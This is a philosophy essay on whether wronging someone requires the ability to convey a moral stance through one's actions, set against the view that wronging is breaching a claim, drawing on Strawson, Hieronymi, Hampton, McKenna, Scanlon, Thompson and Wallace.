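# Whether an agent must be able to make moral statements through its actions in order to wrong others

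## Harming someone, acting wrongly and wronging someone

In moral philosophy, to wrong someone is to do a wrong to that person in particular, which gives them a complaint of their own. A thief wrongs the owner, and a man who breaks a promise wrongs the person he made it to. Philosophers who agree about such cases disagree about what a being must be capable of before it can wrong anyone. One proposal is that it must be able to take a moral stance towards other people through its actions, and so convey something about how one may treat them.

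A rock falling from a cliff, a dog biting your hand, a driver reversing over it while looking at his phone, and a man stamping on it to hurt you could all break the same bones. The man who stamped on your hand wronged you. Most people would say the driver did too, though he had nothing against you and may not have known you were there. The rock did not wrong you. The dog is harder to classify than the rock because it acted, but few people would think it owes you an apology. Its owner might owe you one, as might a quarry company that had left the rock loose. Since the injury is the same in each case, the difference must lie in what caused it.

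### Harm without wrong, and wrong without harm

The usual account of harm comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as anything in which a person has a stake. All four crushed hands are harms in this sense. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) revive Feinberg's distinction between harms and wrongs because they think writers on the effects of software have treated the two as the same. An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, whereas people who put up shoddy buildings in an earthquake zone can. Diberardino and colleagues quote the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who likewise holds that the victim of a wrongful act may suffer just the harm that natural causes would have brought, and that the conduct behind it makes it a wrong.

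Many harms wrong nobody. If you attack a stranger without provocation and she injures you in defending herself, she has harmed you but not wronged you. Similarly, an employer with good grounds for a layoff harms the person it dismisses, and a doctor who gives a cancer patient a well-judged dose of radiation damages the patient's body.

Wrongs without harm are rarer, but Diberardino and colleagues adapt a good example. A job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's hiring software rejects her because she belongs to a legally protected group; Company B offers her a job, which she gladly takes. She disliked Company A and would have turned it down anyway, so the rejection cost her nothing, and yet she was entitled to fair consideration and did not get it. (They write that the algorithm wronged her. Whether it could have done so, or only the company could, depends on the abilities a wrongdoer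 needs.)

Another example from Diberardino and colleagues is less convincing. A large hospital system used an algorithm to decide which patients needed extra care. The algorithm was biased against Black patients because it used the cost of past care to measure how ill people were. They hold that it also wronged the white patients, who benefited, because the system treated everyone in it unjustly. The system was certainly unjust, but it is hard to say what complaint the white patients have on their own behalf, as opposed to a good reason to object on behalf of others.

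That doubt points to the difference between acting wrongly and wronging someone. A hiker who topples an ancient rock formation for fun, on land that nobody owns or visits, has probably acted wrongly, though no particular person can complain of being wronged. Some philosophers think that when we act wrongly in our dealings with one another, we always wrong someone. Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, treats interpersonal morality as a set of directed obligations, or duties owed to particular individuals, so every breach wrongs someone. On this view, the hiker's act, if it is wrong, is wrong under some other part of morality.

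### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Blameworthiness is a separate question, and it comes in degrees. A woman who steals money to pay for a sick child's treatment seems less to blame than one who steals it to buy video games, even if both have wronged the owner.

Much of the modern discussion of blame goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1963). His official subject was whether blame could survive the truth of determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything we do. He thought both sides had overlooked the ordinary fact that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us. Strawson also used the example of a hand. If someone treads on it by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt or malice, but only contempt or malice will provoke a certain kind and degree of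 resentment.

Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and similar responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us in their actions. Indignation is the same sort of reaction on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the corresponding reaction in the person who acted. He thought that all of these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another some reasonable degree of regard. He also noted that in some behaviour, such as insults and deliberate rudeness, the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude displayed. A theory that ties wronging people to what actions convey can start from such cases, but it may fit insults without fitting theft.

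Strawson then considered two kinds of plea that make resentment give way. Pleas such as "he didn't realise", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative" are reasons to see the injury differently. You still regard the man as someone who owes you consideration, but you learn that he did not withhold it on this occasion. Pleas such as "he's only a child" are reasons to see the agent differently. Demanding regard from him is out of place, and you shift towards what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which you think about how to manage, treat or train someone. Strawson wrote that you can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with him. Gary Watson gave the two kinds of plea their standard names, excuses and exemptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

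Strawson included people who wholly lack a moral sense among the exempt. To the extent that we see someone in that light, Strawson held, we do not see him as subject to the demands that moral obligation involves, or as a member of the moral community. Strawson did not go on to conclude that such a person has no obligations to breach and so cannot wrong anybody. He was describing how we regard people and when resentment lapses, and it takes a further argument to get from "we should not resent him" to "he did you no wrong".

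Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, gives a reason to be careful with that step. She reads Strawson, and Wallace in his earlier work, as holding that an excuse shows the agent only appeared to do wrong, because he bore no ill will. That sounds right for the man who was pushed onto your hand, but Kelly's examples are different. They include a parent under strain who yells at her child, a mistreated child who bullies another, a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders and a man with paranoid schizophrenia who commits an act of hateful violence. All of them act intentionally, for reasons open to moral criticism, and all have at least a partial excuse. Kelly thinks they acted wrongly, but that we should still blame them less or not at all.

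Kelly's explanation is that the two judgements depend on different standards. An act is wrong if one could not justify acts of that type to the people they affect, while an excuse bears on whether it is fair to blame this particular agent, given the difficulties she faced. Moral principles have to be general enough for people to learn and use, so they leave out most of what makes it hard for a particular person to comply. Kelly writes that we would not expect someone having a paranoid attack to hold back groundless accusations, but we might well believe that the people he accused "were done wrong". She extends the point to people who cannot respond to morality at all. In her view, moral standards still apply to them, partly because most people can meet those standards and partly because it would be arrogant to presume to know who cannot.

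If Kelly is right, an agent can wrong someone without being to blame. But she describes the agents in her cases as showing moral disregard for others in what they do, so nearly all of her cases are compatible with the view that wronging requires the ability to show disregard.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient is one that others can treat rightly or wrongly. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. On the usual view, a dog is also a patient and not an agent, so you can wrong a dog by kicking it, but a dog that bites you doesn't wrong you.

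Many definitions of an agent are more demanding. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, requires the ability to tell right from wrong and to answer for one's actions. That is fine for most purposes, but it assumes that whoever can act wrongly is also fit to face blame, which Kelly disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) starts with cases where blame means only causation, as when we say that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour or a cat for a broken vase. A candidate for moral blame must at least be able to reflect, deliberate and carry out a decision, which mosquitoes cannot do. Children and psychopaths are the difficult cases, because they can act in ways that we naturally call cruel without fully understanding, or caring about, the norms they break.

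Susan Wolf criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their own values. She objected that someone's values might be the product of a terrible childhood, and that tracing an act to such values is a shallow way of holding the person responsible. Watson replied in 1996 by distinguishing two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it reflects what they value and where they stand. Accountability involves holding the person to a demand and responding adversely when they fail to meet it. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, tests for accountability by asking whether it is fair to sanction the person for what they did.

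Suppose the man who stamped on your hand grew up among people who treated everyone brutally. The act is still attributable to him, because his cruelty is his own and reflects something true about him. But it may be unfair to hold him to a standard he had almost no chance of learning to respect. Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, reject this distinction between attributability and accountability. They hold that if an act reflects a person's judgements in the right way, nothing more is needed to hold them accountable for it.

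### The expression requirement

The thesis is that an agent can wrong others only if it can take a moral stance towards them through its actions. A moral stance is a position on how one may treat a person, such as that her pain counts for nothing or that her consent is needed. An act can convey such a stance, and so make a moral statement, even if the agent did not mean to communicate anything. For example, a burglar who hopes nobody will notice the theft still acts as though the owner's claim on her property did not matter.

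This expression requirement is only a necessary condition for wronging others, so a being that meets it may still never wrong anyone. A being that cannot make moral statements through its actions never wrongs anyone, however much harm it does and however malicious its behaviour looks.

The expression requirement also concerns an ability, so a particular act need not convey anything. Suppose instead that the driver had put his phone away and checked his mirrors, as he always does, but for a moment misread what he saw. His mistake hardly seems to express contempt for you, or even indifference. He may still have wronged you if he fell short of the care he owed you. The requirement allows for this because he can take a stance towards people, even if he took none at that moment. A stricter thesis, on which every wrong conveys disregard for its victim, would have to show that this case is not a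 counterexample. It would also conflict with Kelly, who holds that an act can be wrong even when it expresses no ill will.

The weaker thesis has its own difficulty, because it must explain why an ability matters even when the agent isn't using it. Games may offer a model. Only someone who can play chess can blunder at it, because moving a piece counts as a chess move only if the person has that ability, even though the blunder itself expresses nothing. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether wronging people is similar.

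The requirement concerns who can wrong others, which is easy to confuse with who can be blamed. Michael McKenna, for example, holds that a badly enough impaired agent cannot act from a will that is open to moral assessment, but he is writing about whom we may hold responsible. The requirement also leaves open how much an agent must understand before it can take a stance. Talbert thinks that even a psychopath with no grasp of morality can convey contempt by treating someone's pain as no reason to stop.

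On the rival view, to wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, and so to violate their claim, regardless of what the act conveys or what stance the agent can take.

Which view is right affects what a victim may do next. Wallace understands resentment as a response to someone flouting a requirement they owed to another person, which, when things go well, leads to acknowledgement, apology and amends. He contrasts this with a boss who screams at his staff over trouble he caused himself. The staff cannot make amends to him, because they did not wrong him. Resentment towards an agent that cannot wrong you would be defective in much the same way.

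There would be nothing to forgive, either. On Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that the attitude they displayed deserved resentment and disowns it for the future, and someone who forgives accepts this and gives up the resentment. This fits the expression requirement because it centres on the displayed attitude. But people also apologise and are forgiven for lapses that showed very little about their attitudes. Wallace lists this tension among the problems his own theory has to solve. Blame seems to respond to the quality of someone's will, yet we tend not to blame people unless they have actually violated a requirement.

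If a dog bites you, you can be furious with it, keep away from it and insist on a muzzle. But if the dog could not wrong you, only someone else could owe you an apology, such as an owner who left the gate open. If the owner took every reasonable care, perhaps nobody owes you one.

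## How an action can make a moral statement

If a man stamps on your hand and then apologizes, your bones are still broken, but he seems to have taken something back. In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) tries to explain what an apology changes. Her answer contains one of the clearest statements of the idea behind the expression requirement.

### What an apology takes back

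Hieronymi begins by distinguishing forgiving someone from excusing him. To forgive him, you must still believe that he did something seriously wrong, that he is a member of the moral community from whom you could expect better, and that nobody ought to treat you that way. If you drop any of these beliefs, you play down the act, give up on him or undervalue yourself. But these beliefs also seem to justify resentment, so it is hard to see how you could keep all three and stop resenting him.

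Hieronymi's solution is that resentment rests on a fourth belief, which normally follows from the other three. If nobody has marked a past wrong as a wrong, by apology, punishment or other means, it remains in your history as an assertion that people may treat you like this. (She calls the assertion a "claim", but not in the sense of a claim to property.) Resentment is a protest against that assertion. Once the man sincerely disowns it, the protest loses its point, even though what he did was still wrong. She compares this with marriage vows. When a husband walks out, his wife may come to see their vows differently without changing her mind about what he meant at the time.

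In Hieronymi's view, an event can be an assertion only if it has an author. An action carries meaning because it reveals how its author values things, and it could carry none if the author were not "capable of making moral statements with his actions". We do not resent accidents, because they assert nothing about us, and someone who resents a natural disaster treats nature as if it had a moral sense.

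Hieronymi explains the case of children slightly differently. We rarely resent the harm they do, she writes, because their assertions don't carry enough weight. That suggests a child may be asserting something, though nothing his victim has to take seriously. She connects weight with respect, because regarding someone as your moral equal partly means caring what he thinks of you. His contempt therefore matters in a way that a toddler's does not. So an agent could fall short either by conveying nothing or by conveying something that carries too little weight. The expression requirement, as it stands, covers only the first case.

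### Denying the victim's worth

Hieronymi drew on Jeffrie Murphy and Jean Hampton, who wrote *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988) together. Murphy held that moral injuries are also messages, such as "I count but you do not".

Hampton made the idea part of a theory of punishment. In 1984 she had defended punishment as an attempt to improve the wrongdoer, an argument Dagger finds unpersuasive in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*. In her later work, she argued that a wrongdoer asserts through his action that he is worth more than his victim and may therefore treat her as he likes. Punishing him answers that claim by reasserting that the two are equals.

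*Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation* (Gero, 2010) draws on Hampton's account to examine, step by step, how an act could deny someone's worth. A person who intentionally violates your claim contradicts it, meaning that he acts as though you did not have it. You have the claim because of your value as a person, so in contradicting the claim he denies that value. The denial can make you appear worth less than you are, and that appearance can do you what Hampton called a moral injury. Hampton followed Kant in thinking that no crime can lower anyone's real worth, so the damage must be to how far other people acknowledge it.

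According to Gero, Hampton thought that social rules determine what an act expresses. Kauppinen (2014), in *Hate and Punishment*, thinks it is a mistake to liken what acts express to what words mean. You can express love for your wife by telling her so, which depends on linguistic convention, or by going out of your way to comfort her when she needs it. Kauppinen calls the second enacting the attitude, which means acting in a way that others can best make sense of by attributing the attitude to you. Most wrongs are more like comforting her than telling her you love her, since nobody needs a special convention to see contempt when someone deliberately stamps on another person's hand.

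### The act as the first move in a conversation

Michael McKenna takes the comparison with speech furthest. He describes holding someone responsible as a stage in something "analogous to an unfolding conversation" (quoted in Botting 2016, *A dialectical model of moral address*). *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility* (Cogley 2013), a review of McKenna's 2012 book, retells its main example. Leslie tells her friend and co-worker Daphne a joke that includes a racial slur. McKenna calls this a moral contribution, an act that opens a possible conversation about its own moral value. Daphne responds with moral address, telling Leslie that the joke is reprehensible, storming off and later leaving her out of their usual lunch. Leslie may then give a moral account of herself, perhaps by apologising or offering an excuse.

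The first stage depends on an analogy with speaker's meaning, which can differ from the meaning of the words, as when someone remarks on the lovely weather in a downpour. Similarly, two acts that look identical can have different meanings. A colleague who walks past without greeting you may be preoccupied, or he may think you are not worth the trouble. McKenna calls this "agent meaning", and it depends on the moral quality of the will with which someone acts, according to the University of Arizona's summary of his book. So Leslie's willingness to tell the joke reveals something about her regard for the people it mocks, even if she did not intend to tell Daphne what she thinks of them.

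McKenna then asks what an agent needs in order to mean anything in this way. Russell (2017), reviewing McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility*, sets out his argument. A competent speaker must be able to interpret others as well as express herself, because she cannot properly appreciate what she is saying without some idea of how they will take it. McKenna thinks acting is similar. To appreciate the significance of her act, an agent must understand how others would receive it, and for that she must understand resentment and be open to it herself. Without this, she also loses access to an important kind of reason, the kind you give someone when you demand, with the authority to do so, that he stop hurting you.

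Watson and Wallace had already argued that it makes little sense to address moral demands to someone who cannot understand them. McKenna goes further, concluding that a badly enough impaired agent has no will open to moral assessment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means that she cannot even begin the exchange by acting in a way that would invite blame.

This last step is doubtful. A speaker who understands other people badly will often express herself badly, but she can still say things. McKenna's example of an impaired agent is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who strokes a woman's hair without realising that his strength is frightening, and cannot understand why she screams. Cogley says that Lennie's limited moral "vocabulary" makes him insensitive to what is going on between them. But Lennie means her no harm, so even with a larger moral vocabulary he would have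 no ill will to express. A better test would be someone who wants to hurt her and cannot see why she objects.

McKenna also accepts that Lennie acts badly. He denies only that we may hold Lennie to account for it, which leaves open whether Lennie wronged anyone.

Both reviewers have doubts about the analogy. Cogley points out that "What time is it?" is intelligible at almost any point in a conversation, whereas resentment is appropriate only when someone has shown too little regard and so done wrong. We therefore cannot use the norms of conversation to work out which acts are wrongs. Russell suggests that the actual use of language may be what matters, because people need it to articulate moral norms and tell them apart. If so, an agent with no language would fall short for reasons largely unrelated to what its acts express.

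### How much the wrongdoer must judge

T. M. Scanlon's notion of meaning, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), is more modest and involves no conversation. For Scanlon, an action's meaning is the significance that people have reason to see in the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he had. Suppose two nephews visit you in hospital, one because he is worried about you and the other because he hopes to inherit your house. Both do the same thing and are free to do it, but you have reason to feel very differently about the two visits.

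These accounts differ in how much they attribute to the wrongdoer. Suppose a man in a hurry shoves you aside on a staircase and you fall. He may have judged that your standing as a person was no reason to refrain, which is a judgement in moral terms and requires some idea of what it is for a person to have standing. He may instead have judged that your pain was no reason to refrain, which requires no moral concepts. Or he may have made no such judgement, though you and everyone else on the stairs could still reasonably take his act to mean that you did not matter.

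Even the judgement that your pain is no reason to refrain takes more than a lack of concern. A falling rock gives no weight to your pain, and presumably a wasp doesn't either, but neither has made that judgement, because neither weighs reasons at all. The man on the staircase does weigh reasons. He didn't slow down for you, but he might well have done so for a policeman.

Scanlon's account requires only that the agent make a judgement about reasons, since he holds that the meaning of an act depends on what the agent counted for and against doing it. Talbert relies on the same kind of judgement when he argues that psychopaths can convey contempt. McKenna's account also requires agents to grasp moral demands, so they must be able to judge in moral terms, even if they don't do so every time they act.

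Hieronymi's text allows either reading. She writes that actions reveal the agent's evaluations, and a man who gives your pain no weight has certainly made an evaluation. But she thinks we resent the assertion that such treatment is acceptable. A man with no notion of acceptable treatment can hardly have meant that, though he could still have given you good reason to protest.

Hampton's account does not require the wrongdoer to hold any particular judgement if social rules fix what acts express. Kauppinen explicitly holds that an act can express an attitude whether or not the agent has it. A friend of Kauppinen's picked up a guitar at a wedding because his wife urged him to. Some young women gathered round with requests and admiration, which he welcomed, and his wife later accused him of flirting. He protested that he had no interest in them, but Kauppinen thinks his behaviour expressed interest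 anyway, because that was a reasonable way to make sense of it in the setting.

If an action needed only a reasonable interpretation to make a moral statement, too many agents could wrong people. The philosopher David Shoemaker, in *Hurt Feelings* (2019), imagines a three-year-old called Javier who runs to hug his grandparent Patty but refuses to hug Labelle. "No, I don't like her," he tells Patty. Labelle could reasonably conclude that Javier thinks little of her, and for the moment she would be right. Her feelings may well be hurt, but few people would say that Javier wronged her. His message is clear enough, but it seems not to wrong her because, as Hieronymi mentions, a small child's opinion of you lacks weight. Someone who explains moral statements by interpretation alone must also explain whose statements count.

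### Carelessness, secrecy and regret

The driver who reversed over your hand while looking at his phone arguably made a judgement that applied to you, even though he never thought about your pain or your standing. He knew that someone might be behind the car and preferred to go on reading, and that preference covered whoever was there. Kauppinen says something similar about risk in general. We can rightly punish people for exposing others to danger even when nobody gets hurt, and he thinks this is ultimately because imposing the risk expresses an inappropriate attitude towards those exposed.

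This is convincing for people who knowingly take a risk, but less so for people who forget. For example, a woman who has cooked for a close friend for years, always careful of his nut allergy, might forget about it one evening. That needn't mean she doesn't care about him, because people forget even things that matter to them, such as their own passports on the morning of a flight.

Negligence law is a harder case still. As Hershovitz (2017) notes in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs*, it holds everyone to one objective standard of care, so a court may find someone liable even if, through no fault of her own, she could not have met it. Hershovitz believes that wrongs often carry messages, but, like Kelly, he holds that an excused wrong is still a wrong. His reason is that it still breaches a right. Lazar, in *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, is more lenient and holds that nobody breaches a duty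 they could not have fulfilled. In one of his examples, a woman in the Alps calls out to a friend and sets off an avalanche that she could not reasonably have foreseen. She harms the person it buries but breaches no duty to him.

Lazar's condition might excuse the driver who cannot do any better, but it does not excuse the forgetful cook, who could have remembered. She seems to have wronged someone without showing him any disregard, as does the careful driver who misread what he saw in his mirrors. The expression requirement allows for both cases because it requires only that an agent be able to make moral statements through its actions.

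Secret wrongs cause a different problem. Suppose that your lodger reads your diary while you are out, puts it back where it was and never tells anyone. You have a complaint against him, though you will never make it. But nobody has seen you degraded, so Hampton's account fails at the step where the victim appears to be worth less. Hieronymi's account also has difficulty with this case, because she locates the lasting meaning of a wrong in "social space", and only one person knows what happened.

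The usual solution is to distinguish expressing an attitude from communicating it, as Hershovitz does, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes. You express a state of mind if you show it in what you say or do, and you communicate it if you also intend others to recognise it through that intention. The lodger expressed disregard for your privacy but tried not to communicate it. Kauppinen's test works here too, because it concerns what a reasonable person would conclude if they examined the behaviour, whether or not anyone does.

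Others do not require an effect. DiFranco and Morgan argue that using a slur is objectionable even when the speaker is talking to himself, because expressing a morally defective attitude is objectionable in itself. Gero amends Hampton's account in a similar way, so that an act that denies the value behind a person's claim wrongs her regardless of its consequences.

These replies save the idea that a secret wrong expresses something, but they weaken the analogy with conversation. Russell describes how McKenna handles cases where people blame the dead or the absent, by asking how they would respond if the person were in front of them. We could likewise ask what you would say to the lodger if you knew. But a conversation that would happen only if you knew is not much of a conversation. The muttered slur also shows that an act can express a vile attitude in private without obviously wronging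 anyone in particular. The lodger did wrong someone in particular, you, and the natural explanation is that the diary was yours.

A wrongdoer can also disagree with his own act. A man transfers money out of his sister's account to pay a gambling debt. He knows it is wrong and hates himself as he types in her password. He thinks her standing is a decisive reason to refrain, but he does it anyway. If his act conveys that people may treat her like this, it conveys something he believes to be false.

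His sister could reply that she cares less about his opinions than about what he did with her money. He chose to put his debt before her, and anyone who knew the facts could see that ranking in his conduct. She would then be relying on a reasonable interpretation of what he did, and no longer trying to show that he had a suitable judgement in mind.

Hieronymi's treatment of remorse supports the sister. Hieronymi argues that a wrongdoer's change of heart cannot cancel the meaning of what he did, because that meaning does not belong to him alone. His victim has to ratify the change by accepting his apology. If remorse cannot cancel the statement afterwards, it is hard to see how it could do so at the time. But Hieronymi's account of apology fits the brother less well, because the wrongdoer she describes asks his victim to believe that he no longer sees what he did as acceptable, and the brother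 never saw it that way. He can join his sister in repudiating the theft and pay her back, but he has no opinion to retract.

### Whether the statement makes the act a wrong

Some wrongs consist of little besides the statement they make. Hershovitz describes how Alcorn, a wealthy man in Illinois, sued a much poorer man, Mitchell, for trespass. Alcorn lost, and just after the court adjourned he spat in Mitchell's face. Although Mitchell had no medical bills and lost no wages, the jury awarded him $2,000. The trial court cut the award to $1,000, and in 1872 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to reduce it further. Hershovitz calculates that, relative to output per head, the $1,000 would be roughly $255,000 in 2012. If the spit had landed on Mitchell by accident, it would have been just as disgusting, but he would hardly have sued.

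Gero thinks that a statement can wrong someone even when it violates no claim. In April 1963, Martin Luther King led demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, defying a court injunction based on a city ordinance that required a parade permit. On Gero's analysis, the US Constitution gave King an immunity, which means that the city had no power to impose a duty on him not to demonstrate. Its attempt was legally void, so it cannot have wronged him by imposing the duty. Gero thinks the city instead wronged him because, by appealing to the ordinance, it denied his immunity and the value that the immunity rests on.

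This case is ingenious, but it doesn't isolate the denial from other possible wrongs. King might also have had a claim that the city not obstruct him, and the police did arrest him. Gero rejects the idea that violated claims can explain every case of this kind, but King's treatment still involved much more than a denial.

In more usual wrongs, such as theft and assault, the moral statement seems to be an addition to the wrong. If a bicycle theft carries no insult, the owner is still without a bicycle that belongs to her. But Kauppinen holds that wrongdoing in general is a function of the attitudes that actions embody, and he uses this to explain why an assault out of racial hatred is a greater wrong than the same assault for money. He argues that the difference cannot lie in how much the assault hurts, because some victims are thick-skinned. He cites Anderson and Pildes, who thought it ridiculous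 that only the psychologically fragile should be entitled to dignity.

Kauppinen may well be right that hatred makes an assault worse. It is harder to believe that attitudes explain why the assault was wrong at all, because we usually have to know what a person is entitled to before we can tell what an act expresses about her. If you ride off on someone's bicycle, you show contempt for her claim to it only if she did not lend it to you. Lazar similarly argues that a boxer who knocks out his opponent in a legal match does not show disregard for him as an equal, because the opponent has waived his right. Gero's chain of steps also starts from the violation of a claim, and the first belief from which Hieronymi derives the threatening assertion is that the act was wrong. Scanlon goes further. He thinks that an agent's reasons settle what an act means but seldom whether it was permissible, which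 is why both nephews were free to visit.

So in ordinary cases the statement seems to depend on the wrong. The expression requirement could still hold, because wronging someone might require both that the victim has a claim and that the agent is able to take a stance towards her. Hieronymi comes close to saying this when she writes that the wrongdoer's "special moral dignity" makes an injury an offence against us rather than just an unfortunate harm, like a natural accident.

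The examples philosophers use rarely separate the two conditions. In one of Lazar's, somebody pushes a woman out of a window and she lands on a passer-by, whose collarbone breaks. Lazar says she shows the passer-by no disregard, because she had no control over her fall and so it conveyed nothing. But he also says she could not have fulfilled her duty, which would be enough to clear her whatever her fall conveyed. A test would need an agent that controls what it does and acts against someone's claim, but is unable to take any stance towards that person.

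## Wronging as the breach of a claim

On the rival view, A wrongs B when A breaches a duty to B, whatever the breach conveys. An agent that cannot make moral statements through its actions would therefore wrong its victim, provided that it owed the victim a duty. A bicycle thief wrongs the owner simply because the bicycle was hers. Defenders of this view can also explain why spitting on someone wrongs them, by holding that people have a claim not to be degraded. Since rocks apparently owe nothing to anyone, defenders still need to explain how one being comes to owe anything to another.

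### Duties with someone at the other end

A duty to a particular person comes with a matching claim. Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, gives the example of your obligation not to bully him and his claim that you not do so. He might voice that claim by protesting at the time or blaming you later. Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), treats the duty and the claim as one relation described from its two ends, like "kisses" and "is kissed by".

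Thompson calls judgements that describe a single agent monadic, such as "X did wrong in doing A" and "X has a duty to do A". Bipolar judgements join two agents, as in "X wronged Y by doing A" and "X has a duty to Y to do A". A judgement can mention two people without being bipolar. If you lie in reply to an unjustly prying question, Thompson thinks you may have done something shameful, but you haven't wronged the questioner, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of your lapse.

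Courts also distinguish doing wrong from wronging someone. A guilty verdict describes the defendant, and the crime need not have wronged anyone. It could be killing a rare bird or damaging an old building. In a civil suit, one party complains that the other has wronged her and owes her something. If killing people were wrong only in the way that killing protected birds is, the killer would not have wronged the dead, who would be what Thompson calls "raw materials for wrongdoing".

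His main example is Sylvia, who is just ahead of you on the waiting list for law school. You may not kill her to move up the list, to give her organs to five patients, or even to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. If you owe it to Sylvia not to kill her, the fate of the others doesn't cancel what you owe her. If murders were simply bad events, it would be hard to explain why you shouldn't commit one to prevent several.

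Sylvia's interests may not be enough to explain this. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to be under a duty. Frances Kamm objected that I might have a duty to help you by praying for your recovery, though you have no right that I relate to God in that way. Your interest would then ground my duty without giving you a claim. Thompson suspects that Raz's definition works only if we already understand "reason" in a directed sense, and so relies on the idea it was meant to explain. Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, also finds it unclear what entitles us to say that an action wronged someone, and was not merely wrong.

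### Claims and the authority to demand

According to Kumar's (2020) review of Wallace's 2019 book *The Moral Nexus*, Wallace treats the relation as basic and defends it by showing how much of morality it makes sense of. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), Wallace starts with the example of promising to read a friend's manuscript over the summer. The promise gives the friend a claim to the promiser's help that nobody else has.

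Kumar picks out three features of such an obligation. You must plan around it, and can't simply weigh it against whatever else you would like to do. It entitles your friend to expect your help, to resent you if you ignore the promise, and to forgive you. You also owe it to this friend in particular, so you can't break your promise in order to spend the summer urging other people to keep theirs.

Wallace believes all of interpersonal morality has this structure, even between people who have never met. He told the Blog of the APA that you owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, although you never promised them anything. He borrows a test from Scanlon to work out what people have claims to. Roughly, you have a claim against being treated in some way if your own interests make it reasonable for you to reject any principle that would allow it.

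Wallace thinks that rich people who give nothing to relieve poverty wrong each person in need, because each has a claim that the rich contribute their fair share. Kumar finds this implausible. He thinks the poor may hold the rich to account for acting in a way that the rich could not justify to them, even if the rich wrong nobody in particular. If he is right, someone may properly demand an answer from you even when you have not breached a claim of theirs.

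Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), gives the authority to make demands a more basic role. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts and hope for sympathy. His reason to move would then be that your pain is bad, and anyone else who could get his foot off yours would have a similar reason. If you instead demanded that he move, his reason would depend on your authority to demand it and on his being answerable to you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. He thinks we can explain claims, authority and accountability only in terms of one another.

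A passer-by may also tell the man to get off, as a member of the moral community. But only you can permit him to stand there or forgive him for doing so.

For Wallace, your claim explains why you may make the demand, whereas for Darwall, having the claim partly consists in having the authority to make the demand. Darwall's view seems to leave out infants, who can't demand anything. It also restricts who can owe a duty, because he argues that when we hold someone to a demand, we assume that he could accept it and hold himself to it. If a man who could never do this stood on your foot, you might have every reason to push him off, but on Darwall's account he would not be withholding something he owed you.

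### What strangers must have in common

Thompson argues that duties and claims can exist only among beings who typically come to grasp them, whereas Everest is taller than its neighbours whether or not anyone knows it. Some individuals may be too young, too cognitively impaired or too mentally ill to grasp duties and claims. But when one party thinks "I owe her this" and the other thinks "he owes me this", it can't generally be a coincidence that their thoughts match.

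Thompson illustrates this with two imaginary peoples, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who live on opposite sides of the Alps. They have never had any contact, but by coincidence their systems of contract law are identical. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, exchange what sound like the right words, perform the same ceremony and shake hands. Each thinks he has made a contract. Thompson thinks neither has, because one has in mind a duty under Lombard law and the other a duty under Schlombard law, and no single system binds both men.

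Thompson then asks what could put you and Sylvia under the same system when no law is involved. Hume's answer was a shared practice. This works well for chess and etiquette, where people learn the same rules from the same source, but people outside the practice would have no claims under it. Hume could say that sympathy protects them, but sympathy sometimes favours killing a few people for the sake of many. Thompson imagines a well-meaning imperialist who kills several stubborn outsiders to bring better customs to their more numerous compatriots. Hume's view implies that he doesn't wrong the people he kills, but we can't help thinking that he does.

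Aristotle, Aquinas and more recently Philippa Foot looked to human nature. On this view, a sense of what we owe one another is part of sound human development, as eyes and hands are, so it can connect people who share no customs. Thompson's example is the story that Stalin ordered the shooting of Ukraine's blind wandering minstrels. He is sure that Stalin wronged them, whatever Soviet law or custom allowed. But if that is a fact about the human species, it is unclear how he knows it. We learned what the liver does by investigation, and not knowing it doesn't make someone a defective human being. On this view, however, someone who can't see that Stalin wronged the minstrels would be defective, so this knowledge must come to us in some other way, which Aristotelians have yet to explain.

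An account based on shared human nature also excludes other rational species. Thompson considers Martians, and creatures on a "Twin Earth" who are exactly like us but have a separate origin. If wronging requires shared humanity, you could not wrong one of these creatures at a first meeting, even by killing it. An Aristotelian may reply that we have learned about killing human beings from the history of the twentieth century, whereas our intuitions about Martians are much less secure and may reflect some virtue other than justice. Thompson does not find this reply entirely satisfying, and he points out that Hume could say something similar about foreigners.

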